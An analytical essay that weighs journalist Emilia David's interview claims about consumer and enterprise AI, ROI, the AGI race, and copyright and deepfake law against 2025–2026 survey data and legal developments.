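David set out her views on AI most fully in an interview with Dave Reddy, which Big Valley Marketing released on 9 December 2025. Reddy probably recorded it in November, because he described the actors' union's October agreement with OpenAI as last month's news. David also gave an earlier interview for *True AI in the era of AI washing* (2023), a podcast episode from the communications agency Cognito, when she had left Insider and was still looking for a job.

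When she says in these interviews that companies save time with AI, she is reporting what they told her. Her claim that consumers have little use for it is an opinion, which she supports mostly with examples from her own life.

### Consumers and businesses

David told Big Valley Marketing that "there's no point in consumers to be using AI", and warned that this was controversial. Her main example was booking a yoga class. An AI agent can't do this for her because her studio's software has no API, which would let other programs send it requests. The studio also has more urgent problems, such as making its classes easier to book. She would also rather phone her doctor than have an agent pass her explanation to the clinic's agent, which then passes it to the doctor. She argued that ordinary life isn't organised the way a company's workflow is.

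Taken literally, the claim is wrong. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). Some of them use its products for work, as David does, but *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) found that more than 70% of messages from consumer accounts had nothing to do with work. David herself had covered companion apps with millions of users. A product that a billion people return to every week evidently has some point for them, even if people can also waste time on it.

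Her examples work better as a claim about agents than about chatbots, because an agent has to get something done in somebody else's system. Even so, the missing API was not a complete barrier when she spoke. In January 2025 OpenAI had released Operator, an agent that used a web browser by looking at the page, clicking and typing. It could at least attempt the studio's ordinary booking page, but it handed control back to the user for passwords and card details, and entering those is a good part of the work of booking a single yoga class. The API problem also looks temporary, because a few companies supply booking software to many studios, and any of them could open all its customers' timetables to agents by adding one connection.

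Trust may be a more lasting obstacle. According to the business AI site Enterprise DNA, Visa found that consumers were happy to browse with AI assistants but that only 23% trusted AI with payments. The figure suggests that many people share David's reluctance, though it doesn't measure how well the agents work.

She only hints at the best argument for her view, which is that an agent is more useful when a task is repeated often. A shop that handles thousands of refunds can spend weeks setting up an agent and still save time overall. Someone who books one class a week saves a minute or two, and has to check that the agent picked the right day.

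But the contrast with businesses is weaker than she made it sound. In VentureBeat's *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up*, a summary of five surveys from June 2026, 71% of companies said that at most a quarter of their "agents" could complete multistep work on their own. Only 10% said such agents made up most of what they ran. The other "agents" were mostly chatbots.

In 2023, David had described a similar habit, AI washing, in which a company advertises a product as AI although it uses little or none. Her example was a transcription service that quietly sends much of the work to human typists. Calling a chatbot an agent is a milder case. If these answers are right, many businesses in mid-2026 were using AI much as consumers do, by asking it questions.

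### The cloud comparison and financial returns

David expects businesses to matter most partly because she thinks generative AI is following the pattern of cloud technology. One attraction of the cloud is that a company with its own servers pays for them even when they sit idle. GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, have the same problem at greater expense. In VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), based on a September survey, 81% of companies running AI in production said the GPUs they used sat idle at least half the time, which is a good reason to pay per request instead.

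The suppliers overlap as well. In the same survey, 68% of companies used Google Cloud or Gemini, against 41% for OpenAI. The Google figure combines a cloud service with a family of models, so it is a poor measure of the popularity of either, but it fits David's theory rather well, since a customer can rent both from Google.

So far, however, customers switch more than the comparison would suggest. Marshall found that 47% of respondents' companies had replaced the model in a working application within a year, despite the engineering involved. In VentureBeat's June surveys, 68% planned to adopt, add or replace an orchestration platform in the next 12 months. A company that has moved its databases to a cloud provider would not normally expect to move them again so soon. The theory describes how businesses buy AI better than it describes how well sellers keep them as customers.

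David thought it was too early to know the real return on investment from AI, and that a financial return probably wouldn't appear for a while. Companies were telling her about "at least a time gain", and she added that if an organisation valued the time more than the money, it wasn't her place to say that this wasn't a return.

A year later, few companies can show that she was wrong. In VentureBeat's September survey, only 10% had a return-on-investment figure for their AI infrastructure that their finance team had reviewed. 22% said they tracked the return rigorously, but fewer than half of these had a reviewed figure. Yet 63% planned to take on a new computing platform within 12 months. Evidence of a return seems to have had little influence on these plans, since 91% of the companies planning to buy lacked a reviewed figure, as did 89% of those with no plans.

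These numbers cover only infrastructure, which is part of what a company does with AI, and a company without a verified figure may still be making money. In June, VentureBeat reported that 44% of respondents rigorously tracked what their AI computing cost and returned, twice the share in September. The question or the mix of respondents probably changed, since so many companies are unlikely to have stopped tracking within a few months. VentureBeat warns that the June samples were self-selected.

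In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. He called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". This supports David's forecast about money but counts against the claim about time. If employees throughout the economy were saving many hours and using them to produce more, productivity should rise noticeably. Either the savings are still small overall, or employees don't use much of the saved time to produce more, or the statistics don't yet show the gains.

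Some of the time saved by AI probably goes on repairs. Half the companies in VentureBeat's June survey on reliability had released an agent that passed internal tests and then caused a failure that affected customers. An employee who says that AI halved the time for a task may not count the time a colleague spent apologising for the result. David is therefore too generous in accepting time savings as a return, unless the company also knows what its staff did with the time.

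In 2023, David said she asked of any new project why it needed AI, whether and how the company could really do it, and how much it was spending. She also questioned whether every company needed generative AI, since a firm that only wants to find patterns in its customers' behaviour can use a conventional algorithm and far less computing power. Hale (2026) reported in *Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data* that over half of firms had abandoned AI projects because of unclear goals. Asking David's first question alone might have stopped quite a few of these projects.

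### The AGI race

When Reddy asked whether companies were making sure that AI did something useful, David said that people wrongly treat enterprise AI as one thing. In her view, the boom is in the pursuit of AGI, which companies define differently, and that race is hard to quantify but takes most of the attention and fundraising. She was more interested in practical uses that had evolved from older machine learning and in the "quiet infrastructure work" behind them, which gets its funding indirectly.

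An obvious objection is that the practical products run on the leading labs' general models. Older machine learning can still flag a suspicious card payment, but a coding agent such as Google's Jules depends on a large language model and improves when the model does. The labs also sell much of the infrastructure. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reported on 162 companies that had named their main platform for running agents. OpenAI had 33%, Google 24% and Anthropic 11%, so three developers of leading general models supplied about two-thirds of these platforms. What David calls osmosis is therefore fairly direct, since investors fund the race and businesses pay to use the resulting models and platforms.

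Still, she has a good case that better models won't solve many of the problems companies have. In VentureBeat's June surveys, 57% of respondents had traced a confident but wrong answer from an agent to their own missing or inconsistent business information. Suppose a sales department defines active customers as anyone who bought in the past year, while the finance department counts only the past three months. A more intelligent model might detect the conflict, but it couldn't determine which number the chief executive wanted until somebody decided.

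Security is a similar case. VentureBeat found that 69% of companies let at least some agents share login credentials. Among companies that allowed this, 47 of 74 had a security incident or a near miss, compared with nine of 22 where every agent had its own identity. With only 22 companies in the second group, chance could explain the difference. Sharing credentials is unwise anyway, because it makes it hard to tell which agent did the damage.

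Only 5% of companies fully trusted automated tests, yet two-thirds either let agents change live software based on those tests alone or were working towards it. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reported that the share fell from 75% in July to 56% in August and interpreted this as growing caution. But the share had risen between June and July, so the pattern looks at least as much like a change in who answered as a change of mind.

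Almost all of this evidence comes from David's employer, which also runs a conference on the subject. Deloitte's 2026 *State of AI in the Enterprise* report provides an outside check. About 80% of the organisations surveyed lacked mature controls for agents, such as clear rules about which decisions need a person's approval, while 74% of respondents expected their companies to use agents at least moderately by 2027. Deloitte advises companies on such matters, so it has its own reasons to find a gap, but the two sets of results agree.

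David is therefore right that infrastructure deserves more attention than it gets. It is less clear that the AGI race is leaving it short of money. In each of the five areas VentureBeat surveyed in June, 57% to 68% of companies planned to change or add suppliers within a year.

### Creative work and the law

Asked whether AI was a force for good or evil, David said it was both. She explained this best when Reddy turned to creative work, where she separated how AI art tools were made from how people use them. How they were made raises the question of copyright in the training material. Deepfakes and lost jobs come from how people use the tools, and she considers deepfakes entirely separate from copyright. She thought it might be too late to punish companies for past training, but that governments could still regulate the consequences.

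The distinction is useful because solving one of these problems can leave the others unsolved. An illustrator could win a copyright case and still lose work to a model trained entirely on licensed pictures. A fake video of a politician may not infringe anyone's copyright.

David was unimpressed by agreements between an industry group and a single AI company. She understood why groups sign them, but a union in such a partnership can only give its opinion and hope the company listens. It can't dictate to OpenAI as Microsoft might. She wanted a coalition that included the actors' and writers' guilds, the studios and politicians. It would first decide whether it most valued innovation, artists' integrity or people's privacy.

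That would probably give artists more protection, but it would take much longer. OpenAI tightened its rules on imitating real people within three weeks of releasing its video generator Sora 2, after the actor Bryan Cranston and his union complained. Union contracts are an option between a partnership and a grand coalition. Writers and actors won terms on AI in their contracts with the studios after their 2023 strikes, and their unions can enforce those terms. David might well agree, since in the Cognito interview she welcomed the contract that Insider's staff had just won and said journalists were discovering the power of collective work.

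US law has developed piecemeal, roughly along the lines she drew. Copyright has mostly been left to the courts, which haven't settled it. The Rio Times reported in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (November 2026) that two California judges had ruled for AI companies on fair use in June 2025, though one said such copying would often be illegal. In September 2026 an appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on a rival's case summaries, but the court distinguished that tool from generative AI.

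David's doubt about punishing past conduct now looks too strong, because Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books. The settlement received final approval in July 2026. The claims concerned how the company got the books, because the judge had already ruled that training on them was fair use.

Legislators have acted more directly on deepfakes. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 protects people's voices from imitation. David was probably referring to this law when she named Nashville, along with California and Texas, as an exception to governments' lack of interest in regulating AI.

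Congress has since become more interested, though mainly in the most powerful models. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, described three major proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None is law, and none would override stronger state rules. So the states remain as important to artists as David suggested, and there is still no general agreement of the kind she wanted.

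Her 2023 prediction about her own profession rested on a weaker argument. She said that human curiosity would keep its value because chatbots couldn't yet ask questions that weren't in their database. But language models compose new sentences from patterns learned in training rather than picking them from a database, and ChatGPT could already suggest an original interview question at the time. David's working habits are a better argument for human reporters. She said that she always had to talk to the company behind a project, preferably to someone who would answer her within hours. A chatbot can draft the questions, but a source may be more willing to confide in a reporter they know.

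### Catastrophic risk

David takes no position in either interview on whether AI could cause a catastrophe, or on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Neither host asked her. Her comments on AGI are about money and attention, and she didn't say whether she expects anyone to build it or whether it would be dangerous. She may have discussed these questions elsewhere, including in her interview for Coffee with Journalist's *Emilia David, VentureBeat* (2024). Her VentureBeat author page lists responsible and ethical AI among her subjects, but her coverage doesn't establish her views, because her choice of stories also depends on her beat, her editors and the week's news.
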